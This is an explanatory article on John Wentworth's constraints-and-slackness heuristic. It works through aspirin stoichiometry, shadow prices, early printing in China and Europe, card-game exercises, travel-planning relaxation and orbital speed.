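# John Wentworth's constraints and slackness heuristic

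## What taut and slack constraints are

The constraints and slackness heuristic is a method for deciding where effort on a problem will improve the result. Someone using it lists the constraints on the result, works out which ones currently limit it, and leaves the others alone. John Wentworth, who proposed it, describes himself in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* as an independent researcher on the theory of agency and on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved conditions under which two agents that make the same predictions with different internal concepts can translate between those concepts.

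Wentworth published the method on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He began with *Constraints & Slackness Reasoning Exercises*, which LessWrong's *Exercises / Problem-Sets* index dates to 21 May 2019. He meant the exercises for people who have learned to hold off on proposing solutions but then don't know where to start, and he warned that he did not know whether they would teach the skill. The series of posts followed in January 2020. *Technology Changes Constraints* explained the spread of inventions such as printing by the constraints they loosen. *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator*, published on 25 January, turned that explanation into a general procedure, and later posts discussed individual resources.

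A constraint is a limit on what someone can produce or achieve, such as the amount of an input on hand. It is taut, or "binding" in economists' terms, when loosening it a little would improve the result. A slack constraint has room to spare, so loosening it changes nothing. The tautest constraint on a system is its bottleneck.

### Aspirin

In Wentworth's opening example, one mole of salicylic acid (a mole is the chemist's unit for counting molecules) combines with one mole of acetic anhydride to give one mole of aspirin. The amount of aspirin therefore cannot exceed the amount of either ingredient. If a chemist starts with one mole of acid and two of anhydride, and the reaction runs to completion, it produces one mole of aspirin and leaves one mole of anhydride unused. The acid constraint is taut because an extra mole of acid would double the output, while the anhydride constraint is slack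 because an extra mole of anhydride would only add to the leftovers.

After the chemist adds that mole of acid, the flask has two moles of each ingredient and yields two moles of aspirin, with neither ingredient left over. Both constraints are now taut, but they don't fit the definition neatly, because the chemist has to add both ingredients to make more aspirin. Removing half a mole of either one, however, reduces the yield by half a mole. Someone who tested the ingredients by adding a little of each separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

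A software engineer who replied to the exercises described a related difficulty with pairs of services that send work back and forth. Enlarging either one makes the other look like the limit, so the real limit lies in how the two interact. Wentworth answered that an earlier draft had started to cover how to find constraints that interact only loosely, but the subject had quickly grown into the entire skill of model-building. He kept to made-up games instead, where the constraints are explicit in the rules.

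### The book-maker's arithmetic

Medieval books give the same idea a second input and some numbers. According to *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, a related post, the parchment for a single 150-page book took the skins of 12 sheep and cost far more than the writing. Suppose also that a copyist needs 30 days per book, a round figure chosen for the sake of the sum. A book-maker who wants as many books as possible faces two limits:

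books ≤ sheep / 12

books ≤ copying days / 30

The smaller of the two right-hand sides is the output, if a book one quarter finished counts as a quarter of a book.

A book-maker with 15 sheep and more copyists than there is work for can produce 15/12, or 1.25, books. A sixteenth sheep would raise the output to 1.33, a gain of one twelfth of a book. That gain is the shadow price of a sheep, meaning the amount by which the best achievable result improves per unit of loosening. The shadow price of a copying day is zero. A book-maker with 24 sheep and 30 copying days has enough skins for two books but enough days for only one, so the output is one book and 12 sheep go unused. In this case, a copying day has a shadow price of 1/30 of a book, and a sheep has a shadow price of zero.

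Once a book has a price, shadow prices can be expressed in money. If a book sells for 60 coins, the first book-maker should pay up to 5 coins for another sheep and nothing for another copying day, while the second should pay up to 2 coins for another copying day and nothing for another sheep. Wentworth relies on this link in *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator* when he uses market prices as evidence of how taut a constraint is.

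In both workshops, every input with a positive shadow price runs out and every input with something left over has a shadow price of zero. Mathematicians call this complementary slackness: for each constraint, the shadow price times the unused amount is zero. Write *b* for books, *s* for sheep, *d* for copying days, and λₛ and λ_d for the two shadow prices. Then

λₛ × (*s* − 12*b*) = 0 and λ_d × (*d* − 30*b*) = 0.

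With 24 sheep and 30 days, the first product is 0 × 12 and the second is 1/30 × 0. Both are zero because, if some of an input is already unused, one more unit of it would also go unused.

The rule belongs to linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited inputs when everything scales in proportion. For the theory Wentworth refers readers to the engineer Stephen Boyd. Each such problem has a twin, its dual, which looks for prices instead of quantities. In the dual of the book problem, someone appraises the stock of sheep and days as low as possible, under the condition that the ingredients of one book must come to at least one book in value:

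minimize *s*λₛ + *d*λ_d, subject to 12λₛ + 30λ_d ≥ 1, with neither price below zero.

With 24 sheep and 30 days, valuing each sheep at 1/12 of a book and the days at zero makes the stock worth two books. Valuing each day at 1/30 of a book and the sheep at zero makes it worth one book, which is the lowest possible appraisal and equals the output. The prices that give this lowest appraisal are the shadow prices.

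Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that this agreement between a problem and its dual usually holds for convex problems, roughly those in which any blend of two workable plans is also workable, and can fail for others. They also show that a shadow price equals the rate of improvement only where the best result changes smoothly as the constraint moves. The change is not smooth at a tie. With 24 sheep and 60 days, for example, one more sheep adds nothing but one fewer reduces output by a twelfth of a book, so no single number describes what a sheep is worth. The flask with two moles of each ingredient is also at a tie.

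They also show that, where the agreement holds, the gain from loosening a constraint by any amount is at most its shadow price times that amount. A constraint with a shadow price of zero is therefore safe to ignore. For example, extra sheep won't help the second book-maker as long as the copying days stay at 30. The advice to work on the taut constraint has no such guarantee, because loosening it can bring less than its shadow price suggests. If a book-maker has 15 sheep and 45 copying days, a sheep has a shadow price of 1/12 of a book, which suggests that 12 more sheep will bring another book. They bring only a quarter of a book, because the first three sheep use up the remaining copying days and the other nine add nothing.

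Testing constraints with small changes can also fail when goods are sold only in whole units. If customers buy only whole books, the book-maker with 15 sheep finishes one book and has three skins left over. Neither one more sheep nor one more copying day yields another book, so the test would classify both constraints as slack. But nine more sheep would allow a second book, which no number of extra copying days could do. Whole-number problems are not convex, so the rule about small changes doesn't hold for them. The change being tested has to be large enough to produce a whole unit, which here means adding the sheep for an entire book. The figure of 1/12 still holds as an average over many books.

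### Constraints that bind only partly

Real reactions often stop short of completion, as Wentworth notes for aspirin. The reaction also produces acetic acid, and at equilibrium the mixture contains some of all four substances. With an equilibrium constant of 4, chosen here for easy arithmetic, one mole of salicylic acid and two of anhydride give 0.85 moles of aspirin. An extra mole of salicylic acid raises that to 1.33, while an extra mole of anhydride raises it only to 0.90. The extra acid increases the yield by more than eight times as much, so the acid constraint is "more taut", in Wentworth's phrase, and tautness becomes a matter of degree.

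Economists describe the same gradation with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. A standard production function has it built in. With amounts *x* and *y* of two equally important inputs,

output = (½*x*^ρ + ½*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

As the elasticity falls to zero, this formula becomes the smaller of *x* and *y*, which is the aspirin rule. At an elasticity of one, it becomes the square root of *xy*. The table shows how much output rises when one input increases by 1%.

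| Elasticity of substitution | Scarce input, when the other is twice as plentiful | Plentiful input, when twice as plentiful | Plentiful input, when ten times as plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.89% | 0.11% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 0.33% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is zero, only the scarce input limits output. At an elasticity of one, more of either input always raises output, so the plentiful input never goes slack. An extra unit of the scarce input still adds more than an extra unit of the plentiful one, because it is a larger share of a small stock. The heuristic is good advice where the elasticity is well below one or where one input is far more plentiful than the other, and poor advice otherwise. The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. A book-maker with a half-finished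 parchment book needs more parchment and can't substitute anything else, but over the years European book-makers learned to use paper instead.

### Gears and bottlenecks

Many events can make sheepskin scarce, such as disease, a hard winter or a rise in the price of mutton. In the arithmetic above, each affects the number of books only through the number of sheep. Wentworth uses "gear" for a part of a causal model that passes on the effects of many causes in this way. In *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator*, the central gear is the scarcity of capital relative to labor, which results from the economy's whole history.

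A gear is convenient because one can predict a good deal from its state without knowing what caused it. Anyone who learns that skins are scarce can expect smaller books, thriftier use of parchment and more willingness to use substitutes, whatever caused the shortage. But anyone who wants to loosen the constraint has to look one gear further back and find out why it is taut. Penning up the healthy sheep may help if the cause is disease, but it won't help if the cause is the price of mutton.

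The method closely resembles the theory of constraints, an approach to factory management that the physicist and management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularized in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. Goldratt told managers to find the one step that limits the whole plant, get as much as they can out of it, and make every other step keep to its pace. Only then should they spend money to expand it. After that, they should look for the bottleneck again, since it has probably moved. Saving an hour at any other machine doesn't help the plant, for the same reason that extra anhydride doesn't help the chemist. The similarity isn't evidence that Wentworth borrowed from Goldratt, because both ideas follow from the same arithmetic. Wentworth also applies his method to systems that have no manager, such as the economies of medieval China and Europe.

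### Slack as room in a person's life

LessWrong also uses the word, usually capitalized, to mean a person's "absence of binding constraints on behavior". The post that introduced this usage, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises Slack as margin for error that lets a person explore, plan ahead and turn down a bad trade. In Wentworth's exercises, slack is instead a property of a single constraint, and it marks an input that deserves no more effort. In *Slack gives you space to notice reflect on subtle things*, Raemon recalls a conversation in which Wentworth thought the main point of personal slack was to leave people room to notice subtle things and think about them.

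A constraint can fail to bind, even though "bind" and "constrain" sound like synonyms. *Another look at slack*, the short version of a philosophy journal article, illustrates this with the old quip about the law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains the rich by taking away an option, but it doesn't change what they do because they were going to sleep at home anyway. A person can get free of a binding constraint if it is removed, if they have resources that buffer them against it, or if they gain new options that let them avoid it. Personal slack also depends more on how a person's constraints interact than on how many there are. As in the aspirin example, someone with few constraints may have almost no slack because one of them is very tight, and extra resources that don't loosen that one add no slack.

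The two meanings differ on what spare room is worth. The book-maker with 24 sheep and 30 copying days has 12 sheep too many, so their shadow price is zero. But 12 sheep can die before that workshop loses any output, whereas a book-maker who keeps exactly 12 loses a twelfth of a book with the first death. A shadow price describes the current stock, while the spare sheep have some value to anyone unsure how many will survive the winter. *Another look at slack* allows for this by counting a constraint as significant if it would probably matter once another constraint was added.

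## Printing in China and Europe, explained by scarce capital

A book-maker can count sheep and copying days, but nobody can list every constraint on an economy. For something that large, Wentworth proposes a procedure of four steps, with a check between the last two:

1. Pick a resource that goes into making a great many things. Wentworth picks capital, meaning machines, buildings and the money to pay for them, and compares it with labor. Energy, transport and fertile land would also do.
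2. Work out what would happen if the resource were taut, and what would happen if it were slack. Where capital is taut, people do by hand what a machine could do, and investments earn high returns. Where it is slack, machines are common and returns are low.
3. Compare both pictures with market prices and with the technology people use. Then check that the pattern holds across industries. If millers pay far more for capital than weavers do, a general scarcity of capital is the wrong gear.
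4. Predict something further, such as which inventions will catch on or which constraint will tighten next.

Wentworth applies this to the question of why China did not industrialize before Europe. He hypothesizes that capital cost more relative to labor in medieval and Renaissance China, which made machines a poor investment there. He suggests testing this by looking up wages and returns on investment in both places, but says he will not do so himself. Economic historians have done parts of this test for other purposes.

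### Three explanations for one invention

In the 1040s the Chinese inventor Bi Sheng (Wentworth writes "Pi Cheng") made movable type, separate characters that a printer arranges into a page and then reuses for the next. It did not become the usual way to print in China, but four centuries later Johannes Gutenberg's type spread quickly through Europe. Wentworth has offered three explanations for the difference, involving parchment, capital and demand.

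In *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, Wentworth attributes Europe's delay in adopting printing to parchment. Parchment cost far more than copying, so a machine that saved copying labor could take little off the price of a book, and buyers who had paid for parchment wanted fine handwriting on it. After European paper production got properly under way in the 1300s, copying became the main expense, and the press followed a century later. On this account, printing should spread only where the writing material is cheap.

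China had paper long before Bi Sheng, so Wentworth considers scarce capital as the explanation there. Type and presses are equipment, and where equipment is expensive and copyists are cheap, a publisher does better to hire copyists. If scarce capital is the explanation, the Chinese should have avoided expensive equipment in other trades too, and Wentworth mentions windmills, watermills and artillery. The remaining possible explanation is weak demand. Type pays for itself only over many pages, so neither it nor any other method with a large initial outlay would succeed in a country that bought few books.

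In all three explanations, people know of a technique but leave it unused until prices make it worthwhile. The CORE Econ text *Modelling a dynamic economy* gives the example of a firm that can make 100 meters of cloth with either one worker and six tons of coal or four workers and two tons. With wages at £10 and coal at £20 a ton, the first method costs £130 and the second £80. If coal falls to £5, the costs become £40 and £50, and the firm switches to the method that burns more coal. The two methods cost the same when coal is £7.50 a ton, so a fall from £20 to £8 doesn't change the firm's choice, but a further fall to £7 does.

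Other inventions spread at once because people already wanted what the inventions could do. Wentworth's examples are Edison's lightbulb and the Wright brothers' airplane, which came after many failed attempts by others. He concludes that an unused technology will probably stay unused unless a price has recently changed or someone has solved a problem that no one else could.

### Type against woodblocks

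In China, movable type competed with woodblock printing as well as hand copying. A woodblock printer carves a whole page into a single block, a technique the Chinese had invented by the seventh or eighth century at the latest, according to *Printing and Book Culture in Middle Period and Early Modern China* (Lin, 2013). *The Written Word and the Development of the State* (Cheng, Stasavage and Wang, 2023) describes how Buddhist monks developed woodblock printing to spread their texts in competition with Taoists and Confucians. Printed books then gave candidates for the imperial examinations an alternative to expensive manuscripts. In the paper's data, prefectures with more Buddhist monasteries before 845 were more likely to have printing centers under the Song dynasty, but only where the state had not carried out its persecution of Buddhists in the 840s. The paper calls these results suggestive.

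Woodblock printing needed little equipment. *Early printing in Asia* (2020) describes printers who used no press, only a two-headed brush, with one head to apply ink and the other to smooth the paper onto the block. They could make 2,000 copies a day. The "basic printing presses" that Wentworth places in ninth-century China were therefore probably blocks and brushes.

Woodblock printing succeeded early where paper was available, which supports the parchment explanation. The capital explanation was meant to explain why copyists kept their work, but now it also has to explain why printers preferred blocks to type.

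That choice comes down to a sum. A set of type, or font, ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere, and it wears out. In return, the printer sets each page from type and saves the cost of carving a block. Type is worth buying when

(interest rate + yearly wear) × price of font < new pages per year × saving per page.

Suppose a font costs 1,000 coins, loses 5% of its value a year and saves half a coin per page. These figures are invented to show how much each condition matters.

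| Conditions | Yearly cost of font, in coins | New pages per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at 5% | 100 | 200 |
| Interest at 8% | 130 | 260 |
| Interest at 5%, type loses 20% of its value a year | 250 | 500 |
| Interest at 5%, font costs three times as much | 300 | 600 |

Expensive capital raises the threshold, but fragile type or a large set of characters can raise it much more. Low wages may change it surprisingly little, because they make carving cheaper, which reduces the saving per page, but also make the font cheaper. The calculation leaves out another advantage of blocks. A printer can store them and print more copies when buyers appear, but has to take type apart to set the next page.

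### Cheap metal type and thousands of characters

One of Wentworth's readers argued that Gutenberg's real advance was cheap, durable type, which he cast from lead in a hand mold. Earlier printers had used carved wood or shaped ceramic type, which took skill to make and wore out fast. If so, printing required a new insight as well as the right price. Wentworth answered a similar objection about Newcomen's steam engine, which depended on brasswork that nobody could do before 1700. He said that if people had wanted steam engines earlier, someone would have found a design that worked with cruder parts.

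Another reader pointed out that price shifts often result from inventions. Paper became cheap in Europe only after knowledge of it had traveled from China through the Muslim world and Spain, and even then a century passed before Gutenberg. This is compatible with the claim that prices held printing back, but it means that a lack of insight had kept those prices high.

Korea shows that cast metal type was not enough by itself. *The Book Worlds of East Asia and Europe, 1450–1850* (McDermott and Burke 2015) quotes the historian Thomas Carter, who credits Korea with the first printing from metal type cast in a mold. Hippe (2015) notes that Korea had an alphabet, and had such type centuries before Gutenberg, yet saw no economic breakthrough. Korea is a weaker test of whether an alphabet helps, because its alphabet dates only from the 1440s and scholars kept writing in Chinese characters long afterward.

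Many readers objected that the Chinese script requires a printer to have thousands of different characters. One reader replied that casting makes Chinese type almost as easy to produce as Latin type. Setting a page takes longer, but the extra time is spread over hundreds or thousands of copies, and Chinese and Japanese printers adopted presses like Gutenberg's in the nineteenth century. Wentworth answered the objection with his capital hypothesis.

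The economic historian Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, supports the readers who blamed the script. He modeled the choice between blocks and type and found that the Chinese writing system gave commercial printers good reason to prefer blocks. The model also predicts that printers would use type in some specific circumstances, and these closely match the historical record. This is better evidence than Wentworth offers for capital, because it compares blocks with type directly and accounts for the exceptions.

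### Were there too few readers?

Angeles also found that block printing did not make books more expensive to print, so it can't explain why China produced fewer books than Europe. Weak demand could still explain the lower output, regardless of why printers chose blocks.

Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimate that Western European book production grew by around 1% a year over thirteen centuries, and they attribute the growth after 1450 to lower prices and probably also to higher literacy. Our World in Data quotes their figure of some 3 million books for 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. However, their estimates cover only Europe, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* notes, and data on early book prices are too sparse to be meaningful. The sparse price data also weaken Wentworth's claim that book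 prices plummeted once Europe had paper.

Demand in China was large enough to support printing, though it may have been lower per person than in Europe. By 983, some sixty years before Bi Sheng's movable type, printers had put the Buddhist canon, in 5,048 rolls, onto woodblocks. McDermott and Burke describe how woodblocks also supplied examination texts and, later, popular fiction for city readers.

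### What wages and interest rates show

Systematic evidence on Chinese wages starts much later. *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, by Allen, Bassino and colleagues, collects the wages of unskilled men in Beijing, Canton and Suzhou from government regulations, judicial records and the archives of the Dutch East India Company. It converts these wages into grams of silver and compares them with those of building laborers in Europe. In eighteenth-century Canton, the Dutch company's workers usually earned 0.08 to 0.1 taels a day, or roughly 3 to 3.7 grams of silver.

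From 1738 to 1870, wages were highest in London and lowest in Beijing, as the capital hypothesis would predict. But throughout the eighteenth century, wages in Milan and Leipzig were not appreciably higher than in the Chinese cities, even though printers in Italy and Germany had been using movable type since the fifteenth century. If wages there were similarly low when printers adopted movable type, cheap labor did not stop them. Wages may have been higher then, however, because the Black Death had made labor scarce in Europe before Gutenberg's time.

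The best comparison of capital costs comes from grain prices. Anyone who stores grain after the harvest gives up the interest they could have earned by selling it and lending the money, so the price has to rise enough to cover interest and storage. If grain goes from 100 coins to 106 in six months and storage costs 2, the other 4 imply an interest rate of about 8% a year. Keller, Shiue and Wang (2021) used a model of this kind in *Capital Markets in China and Britain, 1770–1860* and found that British interest rates averaged about three percentage points below Chinese ones.

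That gap is in the direction Wentworth predicted, but its size is less impressive. In the invented example above, three extra points raise the number of pages a printer needs by 30%, which would discourage some printers but by no means all. Keller and colleagues also found that over distances under 200 kilometers, capital markets in the Yangzi Delta were nearly as well integrated as the British average. An overall shortage of capital in China may therefore hide large regional differences.

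Both data sets begin about seven centuries after Bi Sheng. By 1770 Britain was starting to industrialize, and its low interest rates may have been partly a result of growth. The figures are relevant to Wentworth's larger claim about automation, but they are weak evidence of what an eleventh-century printer paid for a loan. His check across industries is also incomplete, because he chose windmills, watermills and artillery as cases that seemed to fit. A fair check would include trades in which the Chinese invested heavily in equipment.

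### Different goals, and causes further back

Another reader objected that societies with different goals will make different choices under the same constraints, and that Chinese governments sometimes put stability ahead of growth. This is right in principle, because whether a constraint is taut depends on the goal. But it matters less for commercial printers, who wanted to make money regardless of the government's goals. Those goals affected printers mainly through what the government banned, taxed or paid for, and the analysis can treat these effects as constraints.

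When a reader asked why capital was scarce in China, Wentworth suggested dense population or the difference between rice and wheat yields, but added, "I don't have a satisfying answer yet." Another reader asked whether an inventor of banking would have made a fortune there. Wentworth replied that it depends on why capital was scarce. Banking would not have helped if population growth absorbed every surplus, leaving nothing to lend, or if courts did not enforce contracts, making lending too risky. It would have helped only if savers and borrowers existed but could not find each other, and he thought the Chinese almost certainly had the necessary techniques already.

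Weak courts also make interest rates a less reliable measure of how scarce capital is, because lenders who expect some borrowers to default charge more even when capital is plentiful.

### High pay for coordination

Wentworth used prices again in a later post about coordination, the work of fitting many people's activities together. Examples include finding customers, matching drivers with riders and getting a company's departments to work toward the same product. Jobs that consist largely of coordination tend to pay very well, and the people in them who handle more complicated coordination tend to earn more. Most of the highly valued technology start-ups he considered also sell coordination. He infers that coordination is a very taut constraint on the modern economy.

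Wentworth argues that cheap travel and communication have vastly increased the number of people who could work or trade together, while human brains have barely changed. As the old limits loosened, coordination became the next constraint. He predicts that a freelancer will usually earn more by getting better at finding clients than by getting better at the craft. He also expects large organizations to standardize roles, because people can deal with "a lawyer" or "a developer" without knowing the individual.

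One reader objected that coordinators may earn rents, payments they can demand because others have no way around them. Once every driver and rider uses the same app, its owner can charge for access and decide what business people may do through it. Coordination would then pay well even if the coordinator made the economy less efficient. A marketplace that adds 10 coins to the value of each sale and a gatekeeper that adds nothing can both charge 3 coins, so the fee alone doesn't distinguish them. Another reader noted the opposite problem, that people who reduce coordination costs, for example by organizing conferences, often capture almost none of the benefit.

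As the first reader conceded, the freelancer is a better case for Wentworth because a freelancer has no captive network. But a freelancer who finds more clients may only be taking them from a competitor. The extra income would be evidence that coordination limits what one freelancer earns, but not that it limits what the economy produces. Better evidence would be a rise in total output after coordination became easier for everyone.

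### Whether the method can be wrong

Every explanation in the printing debate fits into the inequality for buying type. Cheap casting lowers the price of a font, thousands of characters raise it, weak demand reduces the number of pages, and scarce capital raises the interest rate. One reader put the casting objection in Wentworth's terms, as a constraint on the supply of letters. If any explanation can take this form, saying that some constraint was taut rules out almost nothing.

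A claim that a particular constraint explains an outcome is wrong if loosening the constraint would not have changed the outcome. Wentworth's hypothesis implies that a Chinese printer with a cheap enough loan would have bought type, while Angeles's work suggests that most printers would have kept using blocks. The imperial court is close to a test case because it had plenty of money, and it did print with movable type in the eighteenth century. But it used type for very long works in small editions, where carving a block for every page would have been wasteful, so its choice fits both explanations.

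The capital hypothesis predicts high returns on investment in China, but Wentworth adds that investors there may have had trouble collecting them, so low recorded returns would fit the hypothesis as well as high ones. To test it, someone would have to decide beforehand which returns to measure, and in which century, and accept low ones as evidence against it.

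## Predicting the bottleneck in card games, travel plans and spaceflight

Games are easier to study than Chinese history, which nobody can rerun with cheaper loans, because a game's rules state every constraint and a player can check a prediction by arithmetic. In *Constraints & Slackness Reasoning Exercises*, Wentworth invents three games, makes small changes to the conditions of each, and asks which constraint will be taut each time. He gives no answers, so the solutions below are calculations from his rules.

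### The card game

The player starts each turn with five random cards from a deck and three points of mana. Playing a card uses one point, and all the cards go back into the deck at the end of the turn. Most cards are ordinary ones such as Attack. The player can add one of two special cards to the deck: Energy, which gives two points of mana, or Draw, which gives two more cards.

If the rest of the deck is all Attack, the player runs out of mana after three attacks and has two cards left over. Mana is taut, so Energy is the better addition. The answer is less obvious once the deck already contains some Energy cards. Each one brings in one mana more than it costs, but it also takes the place of an Attack. With *k* Energy cards in a hand and the rest Attack,

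attacks played = min(3 + *k*, 5 − *k*).

A hand with no Energy cards allows three attacks. A hand with one allows four, which use up both the mana and the cards. A hand with two allows only three, because the player has five mana but just three Attacks to spend it on.

In a 25-card deck with two Energy cards, 63% of hands contain no Energy, so mana is usually taut and adding an Energy card helps more than adding a Draw card. With eight Energy cards in the deck, 53% of hands contain two or more, so cards are usually taut and Draw is the better addition. The table shows the average number of attacks per turn if the player plays every hand as well as possible.

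| Energy cards in a 25-card deck | No card added | Energy added | Draw added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 3.19 |

Draw becomes a better card to add than Energy when the deck has five Energy cards, an average of one per hand. Mana and cards also balance at that number. The differences are small because each special card loosens one limit and tightens the other. Energy takes up a place in the hand, and Draw uses mana. With four or five Energy cards in the deck, the player would do better to add neither. With eight, adding a plain Attack would raise the average to 3.20, slightly more than adding Draw would, so the deck is short of Attacks rather than cards in general.

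In another scenario, half the deck is Attack and half is Defend, and only one type is useful each turn. In a large deck, half of all hands have fewer than three useful cards, and only 19% have more than three. Cards are usually taut, so Draw is better. If the deck is 30% Attack and 70% Defend, mana is usually taut when the player needs Defend, and cards are usually taut when the player needs Attack. Draw is better unless the player needs Defend on more than about two thirds of turns.

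Wentworth also considers a deck in which one card wins the game. One mana is enough to play it, so the difficulty is finding it, and Draw is better than Energy. But three mana is enough for only two Draws and the winning card. If the deck has so many Draws that the player often holds three or more, mana becomes taut and Energy becomes worth adding.

### Machines and Machine Shops

In the exploration game, a player starts on a mostly hidden map with a home base and one unit, which can be a scout, settler, worker or warrior. Wentworth changes the conditions, for example by revealing the map or placing a rival nearby, and asks which unit the player should choose.

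In the third game, players buy cards that produce resources, and the first to collect a certain amount wins. On the first turn a player can spend everything on three Machines, which each produce one resource per turn, or on one Machine Shop, which produces one Machine per turn. After *t* turns the three Machines have produced 3*t* resources. If each new Machine starts producing on the turn after the Shop makes it, the Shop's Machines have produced *t*(*t* − 1)/2. Both totals are 21 after seven turns.

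The better choice therefore depends on how many turns remain. A player who needs 45 resources gets them in ten turns with the Shop and in fifteen with the Machines, but late in the game too few turns remain for the Shop to overtake the Machines. These figures assume that the player saves everything. A player who reinvests has an extra reason to prefer the Machines, because they produce resources to spend from the first turn.

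Another set of questions involves two resources, diamonds and rubies. The player can buy a Machine that makes two diamonds a turn or one that makes a single resource of the player's choice. Suppose winning takes both resources. If Machines for both are common, the player should take the two diamonds and get rubies from another Machine later. If ruby Machines are rare, the ruby constraint is likely to be taut and the flexible Machine is better. If players can trade, the choice depends on how scarce each resource is among all of them. When the others already produce plenty of rubies, the player can make diamonds and trade some for rubies.

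### Do the exercises teach the skill?

Wentworth asked readers for feedback, especially those who did not already have the skill. The post has only three comments, according to LessWrong's index, and no commenter reported trying the scenarios. One comment is from a reader who programmed a version of the card game, and the other two are a software engineer's objection and Wentworth's reply.

A few months later LessWrong held a contest for exercises. In *Rationality Exercises Prize of September 2019 ($1,000)*, Ben Pace (2019) praised one prizewinner's problems for being simple yet confusing and for having clear answers. Wentworth's games are also simple and sometimes confusing, but a reader who gets one wrong can find out only by doing the calculation. The prizewinner had rarely heard in detail from anyone who tried his problems, and said he would be more open about the answers if he rewrote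 them. It is still unknown whether practice on invented games makes anyone better at finding real bottlenecks.

### When constraints interact

The engineer works on distributed systems, which are programs that run across many connected computers. He agreed with the basic advice but objected that real constraints often interact, as in his example of two services that send work back and forth.

Suppose each of two services can handle 100 messages a second and every job sends ten messages to each, so together they finish ten jobs a second. Doubling the capacity of one service doesn't raise output, because the other is still at its limit. Cutting the messages per job to each service from ten to five doubles output with the same capacity. An engineer who lists only the capacities will miss that option. The engineer who raised the objection said his job was more like a vet's or a zookeeper's than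 a mechanic's, because he can't model all the interactions and has to rely on fuzzier methods.

Wentworth replied that explaining how to separate constraints had turned into explaining all of model-building. This is a significant concession, because players of the games start with a list of separate constraints, whereas in most real problems making that list is the hard part. *The Think It Faster Exercise*, a later LessWrong post, describes a similar difficulty. Its writer was still trying to make mapping constraints a reliable habit, because it involves so many smaller skills.

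### Booking the flight before the ride to the airport

Wentworth returned to this problem in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*. When he visits his parents for the holidays, he books plane tickets without planning how he will reach the airport, because taking a train, hailing a car, or driving and parking would all work. He ignores the constraints he expects to satisfy easily, solves the remaining problem, and then adjusts the plan to meet the constraints he ignored. Ignoring constraints this way is called relaxation.

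Predicting the bottleneck greatly reduces the number of options to search. Suppose a trip involves ten decisions with five options each, which makes nearly ten million possible plans. If the hard constraints concern only three of the decisions, such as the date, time and price of the flight, the traveler has 125 combinations to compare. If the other seven decisions can then be made one at a time, they add only 35 options, for a total of 160. This works because most constraints involve few variables. Whether the traveler reaches the airport an hour before takeoff depends on when they arrive and when the flight leaves, but not on whether they have packed a toothbrush.

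Relaxation can also show that a plan is impossible. Removing constraints never makes the best available result worse, so if no flight fits the budget even when the traveler ignores the cost of hotels and meals, no choice of hotel will make the trip affordable.

The method fails when someone relaxes a constraint that is taut. Wentworth imagines turning up at the airport on December 22 and asking what flights are available. A founder makes the same mistake by assuming that customers will be easy to find or that employees with different specialties will coordinate easily. But a founder with a reasonable budget can safely treat money as interchangeable with anything that Walmart or Home Depot sells.

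In the aspirin example, "taut" described a constraint that limits the result, but in travel planning it describes one that will be hard to meet later. A constraint can be taut in the first sense and not the second. For example, the need to arrive an hour early may well determine when the traveler's alarm goes off, so loosening it would allow more sleep. The traveler can still safely leave it until last, because they can always set the alarm earlier.

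Some of Wentworth's readers recognized the method from their own work. One who translates songs starts with the title, the cleverest lines and any wordplay, because every finished line restricts what can go next to it. Another reader saw a drawback in how people shop, since travelers choosing a flight can consider little beyond the place, time and price, which leaves airlines almost no incentive to improve the wifi or food.

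### Starting with the hardest part

Wentworth concludes that people should usually begin with the hardest part of a problem, because it restricts the solution most. If a traveler has $1,000 and flights cost $800, only $200 is left for hotels. If the traveler picks $600 worth of hotels before looking at flights, they will have to start again.

The song translator added a second reason to start with the hard part: it may turn out to be impossible. Suppose a project has an easy part that always succeeds and a hard part that works half the time, and each takes ten days. Starting with the easy part always takes 20 days. Starting with the hard part takes 15 on average, because half the time the project ends after the first ten days.

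The rule needs adjusting when the parts differ greatly in length. Suppose the hard part takes 100 days and fails half the time, while the easy part takes one day and fails a tenth of the time. Starting with the easy part takes 91 days on average, and starting with the hard part takes 100.5. The part with the greatest chance of failure per day of work should come first. A traveler should check that a passport is valid before spending an evening comparing flights, even though the passport is probably fine.

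Wentworth advises beginning with the hardest part, but makes an exception for people who do not yet have a fair idea of which constraints are taut. Someone new to a field learns how it behaves by working on a problem that looks easy, and may discover that it isn't. Starting with an easy problem can also build confidence or produce something useful for later.

### Learning from failed ideas about reaching orbit

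To show how someone might get that idea in an unfamiliar field, Wentworth takes the problem of putting an object into orbit without a big rocket. He starts with four deliberately naive proposals:

- lift the object to the edge of space with a weather balloon and use a small rocket for the rest
- fire it from a huge gun
- throw it off a tower that reaches into space
- whirl it around on a long tether and let go

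The balloon and the tower both get the object up to space or close to it, but it then falls back down because staying in orbit requires great sideways speed. Wentworth infers that height is a slack constraint and sideways speed a taut one. Someone looking for further ideas can ignore height, since a tall tower could supply it later, and concentrate on speed.

He puts the speed needed for orbit at about 32 times the speed of sound, which is too high. In a circular orbit, gravity bends the object's path exactly as much as the Earth's surface curves away beneath it. This requires a speed of √(*gr*), where *g* is the strength of gravity at that height and *r* is the distance from the center of the Earth. At 200 km up, *g* is about 9.2 m/s² and *r* about 6,580 km, so the speed is 7.8 km/s, or roughly Mach 23 by the speed of sound at sea level. Mach 32 is almost 11 km/s, close to the speed needed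 to escape the Earth.

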